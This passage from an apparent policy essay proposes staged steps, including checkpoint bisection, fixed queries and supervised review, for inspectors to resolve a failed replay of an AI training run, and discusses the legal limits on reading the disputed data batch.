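Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings gradually, from requests for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. For a failed replay, an agreement could limit access to the data with the following steps:

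1. The computers repeat the replay with the original type of chip, software versions and settings. If they still disagree with each other, engineers examine the computers, not the data.
2. The developer reruns the segment and declares a checkpoint halfway through. The computers replay the first half to find out which half contains the fault, then divide that half again.
3. Software answers a fixed list of questions about the batch where the fault occurred.
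4. A few approved reviewers read that batch in the developer's building, with names masked where possible, under rules like those in the *New York Times* case.

Ten rounds of halving reduce a segment of 1,000 steps to a single step, and its 4 million documents to 4,000. The replays add up to about 1,000 steps, as much computing as replaying the segment once more. The method needs near-exact reproduction, because small deviations in every step might each stay within the tolerance.

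Reading the batch may also be unnecessary. If a developer secretly trained on extra data, the declared batch will not contain the extra data, and reviewers could read all 4,000 documents without finding anything wrong. The evidence of cheating is that the declared documents do not produce the declared weights. The agreement could therefore treat an unexplained mismatch as a violation after the second step, and reserve the last two steps for questions about what the declared data contain.

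An EU authority with statutory powers would have a better legal case for reading one suspicious batch than for routine sampling, because a request after a failed check is more clearly part of a particular inquiry. Contracts and export rules would be harder to satisfy at short notice, so the developer should find out before the first inspection which customers it must notify, which licensors must agree and which reviewers would need an export licence. If the law or a contract still forbids anyone to read the batch, the inspector can record the question about its contents as unanswered and still keep the finding that the weights did not match.
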